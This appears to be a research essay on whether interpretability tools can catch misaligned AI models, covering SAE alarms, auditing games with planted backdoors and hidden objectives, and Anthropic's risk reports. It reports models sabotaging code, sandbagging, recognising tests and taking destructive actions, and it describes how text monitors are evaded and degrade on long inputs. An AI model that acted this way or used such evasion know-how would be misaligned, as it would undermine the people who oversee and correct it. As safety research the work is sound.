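of the model's training data to expect enough examples of such a backdoor. Suppose it takes 10,000 examples to plant one and 1,000 for the dictionary to notice. A tenth of the data is then enough, before any safety margin. But if 500 examples can plant the backdoor, F / B is 2, and even a pass through all the data won't do. Grosse's reasoning is that a deliberate backdoor should need fewer examples than misalignment that arises by accident, so a dictionary good enough for the first would also be good enough for the second. Both measurements, and that assumption, would need evidence.

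The last check is a game in which a red team builds a misaligned model that tries to misbehave in some specific context without detection, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on it. The red team knows the procedure but not which features are on the watch list. It may build the model however it likes as long as it can explain how such a flaw could arise in real training, for example through poisoned data. In the sketch, the blue team wins every round. Anthropic has since reported a real audit in which a person working with an automated agent identified three overt saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models, but this was a much easier test because the saboteurs were overt.

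### How the case could fail

Grosse lists most of the weaknesses himself, and several of them are serious enough to sink the case on their own.

When a model does harmless work such as writing a scene for Voldemort, a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan ought to be active, and the monitor would end the session. Grosse doesn't know whether any feature cleanly separates a model that is writing a villain from one that is acting like one. The difference may depend on how features combine, in which case the developer would have to monitor circuits and redesign much of the validation.

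Features may also change over time. Grosse worries that a model's internal representations could shift over a long conversation until the model can plan in a way that the learned features don't register. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) has since reported shifts of this sort. Information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can end up represented as non-factual, and the reverse. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. This is a problem for the watch list and possibly a bigger one for the truth features, because the sandbagging experiment depends on knowing which direction represents "true". The finding doesn't show that every feature drifts, but passing tests on short prompts doesn't establish that a tool will work on an agent that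 spends days on one task.

Later training might change features too. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says each dictionary trained on a base model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Google DeepMind evidently didn't want to rely on the original dictionaries for the chat model, though this doesn't prove they would have failed.

Grosse himself calls missing features a hard problem to deal with. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically require larger dictionaries. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (words or word fragments), they expected to need about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65% were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features, so including the rare concept would take about 85 times as many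 for a single layer.

A missing feature does more damage than the tool's average detection rate suggests. Suppose sabotage takes ten separate acts and the tool catches half of all such acts. If each act has an independent 50% chance of detection, the model gets through all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so repeated monitoring makes up for random misses. But the tool might instead catch every act by half of the possible saboteurs and none by the rest, because it has no feature for the way the rest think. The average detection rate is the same, but a saboteur of the second type is never caught, however many acts the tool monitors.

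The validation has two further weaknesses. First, the three model organisms have planted flaws, which real misalignment may not resemble. Second, Grosse can't say when the blue team has won its game. If it loses once, fixes the procedure and wins from then on, it may have learned to catch only this red team's models. But a red team free to plant a very narrow backdoor might find it unrealistically easy to win. Asking the red team for a plausible story is meant to keep the game fair, but people will disagree about what is plausible, and Grosse concedes that the details could decide the result. Because the safety case ultimately rests on this game, a developer eager to release could choose rules that make the case succeed.

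### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an AI safety researcher, asked how the developer would find the features of high concern. By design, they almost never activate in ordinary use, since otherwise the developer would have had to withdraw the model. But a dictionary only learns features that are active on some of its training inputs, and nobody can label a feature without examples of it activating. The developer would therefore have the least data on the features the alarm depends on most.

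The mathematics of training makes this worse. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that when a feature is active on a proportion ρ of inputs, the average training signal for its direction is multiplied by ρ. In ordinary training, a feature present in one input in a million gets about a millionth of the signal it would get if it were always present. The paper proposes a correction that cancels this factor, so better training may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a small example from tests on photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the SAE did not learn a dedicated feature for them. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed purple underparts.

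A feature that is active once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million. A perfect alarm feature that rare would almost certainly look dead by the usual test, so anyone cleaning up the dictionary might remove it.

Goldowsky-Dill went through the ways around this:

- The developer could learn features from the base model, which has had no safety training, and hope that they carry over.
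- It could collect internal activity while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write.
- It could instruct the model to behave badly. This can't be enough by itself, because a safe model should refuse to do catastrophic things even when told to.
- It could disturb the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, though it is unclear how to apply features learned in that state to the undisturbed model.

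Goldowsky-Dill thought features of moderate concern would be easier. A model can lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman, and a deception feature found in that role-play might also be active when the model assures an engineer that sabotaged code is fine. All these routes depend on features transferring from the situation where researchers found them to the one they care about. He thought it was possible to gather enough evidence to call such transfer likely, but difficult to gather enough to be highly confident.

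There is now some reason to share his caution. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives mathematical conditions that the features of an ideal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs satisfied these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to as the test data became more distant from it. A first attempt at a catastrophe would be very distant from ordinary use.

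The sketch acknowledges that finding such features is an open problem and might prove impossible. It suggests that a combination of features could work where single features don't, such as an alarm that goes off when a harmful-plan feature is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would prevent a false alarm when the model is thinking about Voldemort's plans. But a model could evade the alarm by framing its own real plans as fiction, so the combined rule would need its own red-team game.

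### A list of requirements

Most of the sketch's difficulties would come up for any tool meant to catch a misaligned model, whether or not it uses SAEs. (Grosse says supervised probes could fill a similar role.) Based on these difficulties, a plan should state eight things about its promised tool.

1. Target flaw: which behaviour the tool has to catch, in which model and setting. "Deception" is too broad, since it includes bluffing at cards. Grosse's three kinds of sabotage are about the right size.
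2. Coverage: how much of the relevant reasoning the tool can see, and how the developer would discover a gap. A feature count doesn't answer this.
3. Detection rate: a number, with evidence that the misses don't all fall on the same kind of saboteur. Grosse writes only "with high probability" and leaves out figures on purpose, because the research hasn't been done.
4. False alarm rate: a number low enough for the volume of use and the staff available. The innocent test cases should include villains, security research and other work that looks bad out of context.
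5. Stability over long contexts: both rates, measured on tasks as long as the longest the model will do, and again after any further training.
6. Independence from training: a rule that keeps the tool's readings out of training, and some evidence that the model can't evade the tool without having trained against it. Grosse allows that a weaker rule might suffice if training on the features turns out to be valuable.
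7. Completion before release: the date by which the tool must have passed, and what happens to the launch if it hasn't.
8. Action on a positive result: who investigates an alarm, how quickly, and who can shut the model down.

The last requirement is easy to neglect. A reader of the sketch noticed that it assumes, without saying so, that staff will recognise serious misbehaviour in a flagged session and stop it before it does harm. Staff may be unable to look at some sessions, because some outside customers are guaranteed privacy. Grosse thinks a developer might accept this, since the kinds of sabotage that make the logs important mainly involve its internal use.

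A plan should also specify whether it relies on interpretability only to detect misalignment or also to remove it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, draws this distinction in its work on safety cases. Removal requires extra evidence, because once a developer uses a tool to train misalignment away, that tool can no longer provide an independent check that the misalignment is gone.

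With the blanks filled in, the vague promise might become: "Before we release any model capable of sabotage, a monitor of its internal activity must flag 95% of planted attempts to insert vulnerabilities into our code, in tasks lasting up to a week, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 internal sessions. We will not train on the monitor. If it has not met these targets by 1 March, we will postpone the release. Our security team will read every flagged session within an hour and can suspend the model." These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit on false alarms is far looser than in the earlier example because the developer can read its own staff's sessions. Everyone would know if the monitor missed the 95% target, though a sceptic may think that target is too low.

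Many plans won't be able to supply the numbers yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches AI safety cases from the older field of safety engineering, and even its worked example gives the acceptable rate for an interpretability test as "X%". That is fine in a template, but in a plan that already claims low risk, a blank means that nobody has decided what the tool must achieve. The paper also criticises the AI field for concentrating its safety cases on the moment of deployment, when engineers in other fields gather evidence from early design until they retire a system. On that view, a developer should set these requirements before training starts and check them again each time the model or its use changes.

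Anthropic's later experience suggests that a real system will change the list. In 2025 the company released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its deployed models, which it described as roughly the affirmative case that its policy would eventually require. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman said that the report took about six months and came out well after the release of Claude Opus 4, the model it assessed. He said that earlier exercises with hypothetical models had missed important constraints, and that asking which interpretability evidence the company had, or would have soon, changed the team's focus dramatically. The team found that one method it hadn't been prioritising could make part of the case much stronger. It also found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, was central to two or three of the nine routes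 to catastrophe that the report examined.

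## Comparing the requirement with what today's tools can do

Today's interpretability tools can explain some behaviour that researchers already know about, and have helped people find flaws that other people planted. The more ambitious plans need tools that can rule out hidden aims in a frontier model, and nobody has shown that today's tools can do this. In their survey on whether understanding models makes them safer, Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current approaches are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

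Much of the evidence on frontier models comes from Anthropic, which uses interpretability when it assesses its own models and publishes some of the results. These assessments are not independent, and Anthropic has redacted parts of the reports, although its own technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the missing text. The company's admissions about the limits of its tools still deserve some weight, because it had every reason to make the tools look good.

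### Explaining behaviour that people already know about

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is still useful for science, because researchers can choose which prompts to study, but a safety monitor has to work on whatever prompts the model receives.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model from 2026, has an example more directly related to safety. In tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish what a user had asked for. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding affects which fix is needed, because clearer instructions may be enough only if a model is unaware that it is breaking a rule.

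But the recklessness was visible in the model's behaviour, and the analysis helped to explain it. A plan to catch hidden aims needs a tool that finds the problem when the behaviour looks fine. A finding of this kind also provides no detection rate, so nobody knows how often the same analysis would have missed such awareness in a model that had it.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

The best-known favourable experiment is an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with the automated graders used in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them uncovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the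 answers.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing its flaw, so the game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed by itself. Developers have the weights and data of their own models, so the teams' access to both was fairly realistic. The data itself was less realistic, because the researchers had taught the model about the graders' errors with documents that described them, and a team could find those documents. A flaw that arises by accident may not leave such clear evidence in the data.

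Anthropic has since run several exercises of this sort, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) compares them. The Haiku game is the only major one in which researchers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to discover. They had to because the model readily revealed its objective until they gave it intensive extra training not to.

The later exercises relied mostly on an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator tests the model in simulated scenarios. Without human help, it identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had induced in Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the model's instructions. One of the three it missed was a subtle form of sandbagging on research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary incompetence and is one of the dangers the risk report covers. The audit did better on four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become subtly misaligned through realistic variants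 of normal training, rating all four as less well aligned than the comparison models. These results are good, but they mostly support black-box testing, and safety planners can't count them as evidence for interpretability.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model organism that put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. An alignment audit failed to detect this behaviour, even though the researchers hadn't trained the model to conceal it or to avoid mentioning it in other settings.

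Anthropic points out that its monitoring of models in use caught the bugs and that its training monitors flagged the data that had produced the model. The trigger also didn't occur in the way its staff were using models at the time, so a real model with this flaw would have done no harm until their habits changed, for instance with a new tool. This is a fair defence of the overall system, but an interpretability plan could still miss a dormant flaw. A tool that reads a model's internal activity, however accurately, may find nothing wrong in a session where the flaw isn't active.

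All these exercises used small samples. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%, because a tool with that rate would still succeed all three times about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, a developer would have to test the tool on 59 independent planted flaws and miss none. The audit of the three overt saboteurs provides even less evidence about false alarms, because it included only two benign models. Auditors who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both about a quarter of the time.

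### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Much of the hope for an internal alarm rests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025, several research groups compared SAEs with methods that needed less compute to do the same job, and SAEs mostly did no better.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe trained directly on the model's internal activity was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training examples. Probes built from a handful of sparse autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds, which are the ones that matter for a safety plan.

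*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested SAEs in conditions that should favour them, such as very few training examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple baselines in any of these conditions. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts inside a model and for steering its output, and SAEs were not competitive at either. Asking for the change in the prompt steered the output better than any method that acted inside the model.

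A defender of SAEs can reply that these contests favour probes. Someone who trains a probe already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it, whereas a dictionary of features is supposed to reveal things nobody thought to label. The reply has some merit, and the auditing game gives it modest support. But it doesn't help the alarm in Grosse's sketch, because that alarm monitors a list of concepts the developer has chosen in advance. A plan that relies on probes instead still faces the problem of transfer, since there are no labelled examples of a frontier model secretly planning a catastrophe.

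The known faults of SAEs also matter for coverage. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe dead features, duplicated features, features that differ between training runs from different random starting points, and "absorption", where a narrow feature activates instead of a broader one in some cases that the broader one should cover. Absorption would be a problem for a watch list. A general deception feature might activate on most lies but stay inactive on one kind, because a more specific feature that isn't on the list activates instead.

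### Removing the model's awareness of a test

Interpretability has been more practical as a way to check behavioural tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing its internal representation of being tested should make it behave worse.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering to suppress this activity, and ran most of its key tests with and without the steering. It did something similar for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited.

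This is encouraging, because the behaviours that changed least are the ones that matter most for a takeover or sabotage. But the change may have been small either because the model wasn't faking good behaviour or because the steering failed to remove its awareness of the test. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose this kind of misalignment if it were there. It cites earlier published work that supports the method in general, but nobody has demonstrated the method in these settings. Anthropic also didn't use it in its newest and most realistic audits, where the model has real tools on an isolated computer.

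A simple calculation shows how much the missing evidence matters. Suppose that a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model is hiding misalignment by recognising tests, and that steering would never change an honest model's behaviour. If steering exposes 90% of such misaligned models, an unchanged result lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. If it exposes only 30%, the estimate falls to about 7%. The reviewer sees the same result in both cases, and only trials on models known to have the flaw could show which exposure rate is closer to the truth.

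Anthropic relies mainly on data from real work that its staff gave Mythos Preview before release to guard against the model recognizing tests, since real work isn't a test. Steering is secondary and helps mainly with extreme or hostile situations that rarely come up in an office.

### Searching for aims that nobody planted

An open-ended search of a real model is the closest thing to what the ambitious plans require. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks searching Claude Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic judges it "likely, though not certain" that such a search would have caught misaligned goals active across a broad variety of contexts. It doesn't think the search was likely to catch misalignment that stays inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

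A little arithmetic shows why the two cases differ so much. Let *c* be the share of possible situations in which the misaligned reasoning is active, and suppose that researchers examine *N* situations chosen at random with a tool that never misses. The chance that they see the reasoning at least once is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*

If *c* is 10%, examining fifty randomly chosen situations gives a 99.5% chance of catching the flawed reasoning at least once. If the reasoning is active in only one situation in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.05%, and examining 10,000 situations raises it to just under 10%. Researchers don't choose situations at random, and a good guess about what might trigger the flaw greatly improves the odds. But the formula already assumes a perfect interpretability tool, so better tools alone don't solve this problem.

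Anthropic uses much the same quantity in its April update to explain "coherent" misalignment. It describes coherence roughly as the share of inputs that would be found to trigger misaligned computation if we had perfect interpretability. So Anthropic can define what it wants to rule out but can't measure it. The update adds that even with perfect interpretability, it might not always be easy to say whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned.

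Anthropic's February report says that the company doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. The report also says that mechanistic interpretability has explained a wide range of phenomena but can't give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning.

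### A monitor with published error rates

Anthropic, for example, does supply numbers for its text monitors, which are copies of Claude that read what another model writes, including its written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. The monitors don't look at internal activity, so they aren't interpretability tools in the sense used here.

In the April update, Anthropic reports that one monitor flagged all three overt saboteurs and 96% of the stealthiest conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task during an ordinary one. It also flagged 72% of artificial examples of malicious reasoning and 1.2% of normal internal traffic. A second monitor, which also sees the prompt, flags about 1% of traffic. A filter then discards 95% of those flagged items, leaving about one item in 2,000. From these, another stage picks out the few dozen summaries that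 a researcher sees each week.

The weaknesses have numbers as well. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found one strategy that they caught approximately 0% of the time. Length hurts them too. On a set of hard examples, the current version of the second monitor caught 87%. When the researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text in front of each example it caught 63%, and with another 200,000 tokens after it, 32%. (Anthropic notes that the last case is less like real use, where the monitor runs many times during one long session.)

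Readers can use figures like these to argue about whether the protection is good enough. Anthropic instead reports its interpretability findings as judgements, with words such as "likely" and "limited". There may be no alternative yet, since an open-ended search is harder to score than an alarm. Still, a plan to replace a text monitor with an internal one should have to show that the internal monitor does better on the same examples, including the very long ones. There is reason to doubt it would do so easily, given the finding that what a feature stands for can shift during a conversation.

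### Keeping the tool out of training, and using it in time

Two of the requirements depend more on a developer's discipline than on its science. Anthropic says that it doesn't train its models against monitoring of their internal activity. When an audit finds a problem, the company tries to build a separate small test for it, develops the repair against that test, and trains on different data. This keeps the audit separate from the training, so it remains useful the next time. Anthropic acknowledges that the audits still put some indirect pressure on its models, because it changes its training in response to what they find.

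A developer can also break a rule by accident. Under a similar policy, Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise written reasoning, so that it stays informative. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to that reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how far this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. There is no evidence that readings of internal activity leaked into training in the same way, but a safety case that depends on such a rule should include a check that the developer kept it.

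It is not entirely clear when an interpretability tool would need to finish its work, because a model can do damage inside the company before its public release. Anthropic deploys its models internally first. The system card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in the April update, says the company was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally, and the most worrying incidents involved those early versions. A tool that finished its work just before public release would have been too late for that period of internal use.

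### What the risk reports would lose without interpretability

The February report concludes that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible. This conclusion rests on four claims about the model, and the deletion test, applied here only to the interpretability evidence, gives different results for them.

The first claim is that Anthropic's normal training is unlikely to produce a model with coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic bases this mainly on experience with earlier models, the kinds of task used in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing such a model deliberately. It mentions interpretability once, saying it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models, but the claim would still be supported without that work.

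The second claim is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use, and outside testing. Without interpretability, the search would be narrower and would rely entirely on behavior the model could control.

Without interpretability, the third claim, that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from the assessment, would lose the most support. The report says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that models can recognize tests. Steering is one way it addresses this problem, and that would be lost along with the search by interpretability researchers. The remaining evidence would mostly be that the model isn't good enough at deceiving people. It made careless mistakes with dates and accidentally deleted files, which doesn't suggest the reliability needed to keep a secret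 across thousands of conversations. On SHADE-Arena, it completed the hidden task unnoticed only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, though Anthropic says this test doesn't provide strong evidence.

The fourth claim concerns the limits of what the model can plan without writing its reasoning down, and interpretability plays no part in it.

So the conclusion would probably still stand, with somewhat less confidence. Anthropic seems to hold a similar view. In a footnote, it describes a lighter audit that might be enough for a new model trained by similar methods from the same base model. That audit consists of automated auditing, a review of the training data, and SHADE-Arena, with no interpretability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model explains why the company puts so much effort into the question of coherent goals: a model without them is very unlikely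 to be systematically resisting attempts to study it, which makes the rest of the evidence easier to trust.

The April update relies on interpretability even less. Its argument that Mythos Preview would not attempt sabotage depends on the training process, monitoring during training, real internal use, and the model's limited ability to keep secrets. Without the steering results, Anthropic would lose the evidence it cites against the possibility that the model behaves well in extreme situations only because it recognises them as tests. But the overall verdict, "very low, but higher than for previous models", wouldn't obviously change.

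None of this is promissory reliance, and it is reasonable for Anthropic to add a weak source of evidence to stronger ones. The worry is that the stronger ones are becoming less reliable. Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than before. On SHADE-Arena, the rate at which the model completed the hidden task unnoticed while writing out long reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. That is still low, but an argument that a model is too clumsy to deceive its examiners gets weaker as models improve at deception. Something will have to replace that argument, and on present evidence interpretability isn't ready to.

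In one passage, a future tool does support a present claim. Both reports consider whether the model could secretly poison the training data of its successors. One reason Anthropic gives for thinking the danger small is that it expects near-term progress in two areas of interpretability, model diffing (comparing the internals of two models to see what training changed) and training data attribution (tracing a behaviour back to the examples that caused it). It openly rates this as a weak reason. A future tool is more relevant here than elsewhere because the harm would come through a future model, which Anthropic could still examine before using it.

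The other reasons have weakened, however. In February, Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of any such motive as a strong reason and the company's review of its training data as a moderate one. By April, it had downgraded these to moderate and weak. The rating for expected progress in tools did not change, so that progress now makes up a larger part of the remaining case. If the other reasons weaken again, it would be worth asking whether Anthropic has a rule against using a successor that hasn't been examined.

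Anthropic has since raised its overall risk rating, and interpretability doesn't seem to have been the reason. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible", and the two reports from early 2026 gave similar ratings. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the evidence it cited was how models had behaved.

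### The gap

The table compares the eight things a plan should specify about its promised tool with the best available evidence. In several rows, that evidence comes from an audit that used interpretability alongside other methods, or from a different kind of tool, so the table overstates what interpretability alone has been shown to do.

| Requirement | Best evidence today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
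| Target flaw | Three of four teams uncovered a deliberately concealed aim in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tests on concealed flaws in frontier models, for the kinds of sabotage the plan names |
| Coverage | A search of Claude Opus 4.6 lasting several person-weeks, likely to catch goals active in many contexts | A way to measure what the tools can't see, and to find flaws that are dormant during the search |
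| Detection rate | Small exercises with mostly good results, and one complete miss by an alignment audit | A rate for interpretability alone, from dozens of independent flaws |
| False alarm rate | Two benign models, neither of them flagged | A rate on a large sample of innocent work, including fiction and security research |
| Stability over long contexts | Mostly unfavourable: features can shift within a conversation, and text monitors miss more in long transcripts | Both error rates on tasks that last for days, measured again after further training |
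| Independence from training | A stated rule against training on internal monitoring | Proof that the developer kept the rule, and evidence that the model can't evade the tool anyway |
| Completion before release | Interpretability work as part of the assessment before public release | A pass mark, and completion before wide use inside the company |
| Action on a positive result | Researchers review flagged transcripts weekly and escalate serious ones | A test of how well those investigations work, and a rule that says which internal finding stops a model |

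## Estimating whether the tool will be ready in time

The gaps in today's tools would matter less if researchers had plenty of time to close them. A developer doesn't need a tool that finds well-hidden aims until it has a model that can hide them well. A reviewer therefore has to estimate both when a validated tool will exist and when models will have the capability the tool must guard against. An optimistic forecast for the tool shouldn't reassure the reviewer much if models may gain that capability first.

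### Amodei's bet and the 2027 goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He described a kind of brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). A developer would scan a model, treat any problem found, and scan again. He thought these scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed models at ASL-4.

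In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By those dates, the systems would arrive three to nine years before the scan. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2026 was the earliest date he thought possible for the systems, while 2035 was a date by which he felt confident about the scan. But he also worried that the systems would arrive first. He called it a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and feared "we might not have even this much time".

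He also used the risk that the tool would be late to argue for restricting chip exports to China. He thought a lead of one or two years could decide whether the scan essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative. Without the restrictions, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown practically impossible.

Amodei made a forecast but acknowledged that the tool might come too late. He did not say what Anthropic would do in that case. He was "very concerned" about deploying such systems without a better handle on interpretability, and thought it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work, but he didn't promise to hold them back. He also pointed out that the race isn't all-or-nothing, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. That is a good reason to fund the research,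 but it doesn't help a plan that needs the finished tool.

He also wrote in the essay that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is at least three years earlier than the dates in his bet, so the goal either describes a less capable tool or was a stretch target. The wording doesn't make clear which, because he didn't define its main terms. He gave no detection rate or false alarm rate for "reliably", and "most" depends on how people count problems. If auditors know of 100 problems in a model, 95 of them jailbreaks and five of them ways it deceives its developers, a tool that finds every jailbreak and no deception has detected most of the problems but would be nearly useless against sabotage. Even "by 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last.

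Amodei more or less conceded the point when he opposed making companies perform these scans, at least for now, on the grounds that it wasn't clear what a law should require. The same vagueness makes it hard to say what would count as meeting the goal.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In an October 2026 update, it reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from them. This is real progress in using the tools, but it doesn't show what share of problems they catch, and the 2027 goal doesn't appear on the page.

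In the same update, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which was about keeping Claude in line with the constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The company wants more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. The goals that have dates now cover security, misuse investigations, records of internal development, and policy. Anthropic could meet all of them without further advances in interpretability.

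The roadmap doesn't list the 2027 goal or give a test and a deadline for it. Anthropic may not have abandoned the goal, since it says it tries to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't achieve them. The roadmap is more definite about capabilities. Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. It expects to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by then, but it doesn't say that those audits will include an interpretability tool that has passed any particular test.

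In 2025 Amodei mainly wanted interpretability to advance faster, but by September 2026 he wanted capabilities to advance more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* both list interpretability among his four uses for that time, along with operational excellence, alignment, and testing and evaluation. He also still compares interpretability to medical imaging, describing it as something like an fMRI scan of an AI's brain (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

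According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an Argentine news report, Amodei admitted that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, although seventeen months earlier the latest results had made him feel that the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

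### Whether time is the only obstacle

Any forecast of when a tool will be ready assumes that it can be built. In May 2025, soon after Amodei's first essay, an interpretability researcher who had once shared the hope challenged that assumption, arguing that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. "Highly reliable" here means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

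Part of the argument is that interpretability tools miss things. Researchers can't easily tell how much this matters because they have no ground truth, meaning an independent record of what the model is computing. Instead, they measure progress with proxies of varying quality.

Models also seem to have a long tail of special-case rules and partly learned patterns alongside some clean mechanisms. The researcher guessed that deception would be one of the clean mechanisms but could not be sure.

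Proving that something is absent may be the most serious difficulty, because the ambitious plans need such proof. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have looked in the wrong place, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be confident that there is none. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If it contained a billion, a team that understood 99% of them would still have 10 million left to understand.

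The researcher held this view with limited confidence because it is a forecast about science, and a new way of training or studying models could overturn it. The argument supports using interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several, where it can still add a lot if it tends to fail in different cases from the others. The argument does not favour black-box tests, which have equally deep problems.

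Amodei could accept much of this and keep his bet, because a scan that finds a wide range of problems with high probability might still fall far short of 99.9%. Such a scan may be enough for a plan that adds it to strong containment of a weaker model, but a plan to release a superintelligent model because its scan was clean needs something close to 99.9%.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers pick a concrete safety problem and measure whether their method helps to solve it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, soon defended the more ambitious programme of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that researchers were making measurable progress by finding simpler circuits that explain behaviour more faithfully. That programme is attractive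 because a method people understand is more likely to keep working on the next model. But some of its most encouraging results come from small models that researchers trained specially to be easy to read, and frontier models are much larger and harder to read.

The two programmes aim to produce different tools on different schedules. A probe for one known kind of misbehaviour may be ready soon, and some are already in use. Nobody can say when a full account of a frontier model's aims will be ready. A plan goes wrong if it expects the assurance of a full account as soon as a probe could be ready.

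Researchers' expectations have also swung widely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a breakthrough in 2023 that brought optimism and tens of millions of dollars. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams were producing different maps of the same model. Researchers gave up looking for a single correct technique, and the subject has since started to feel exciting again.

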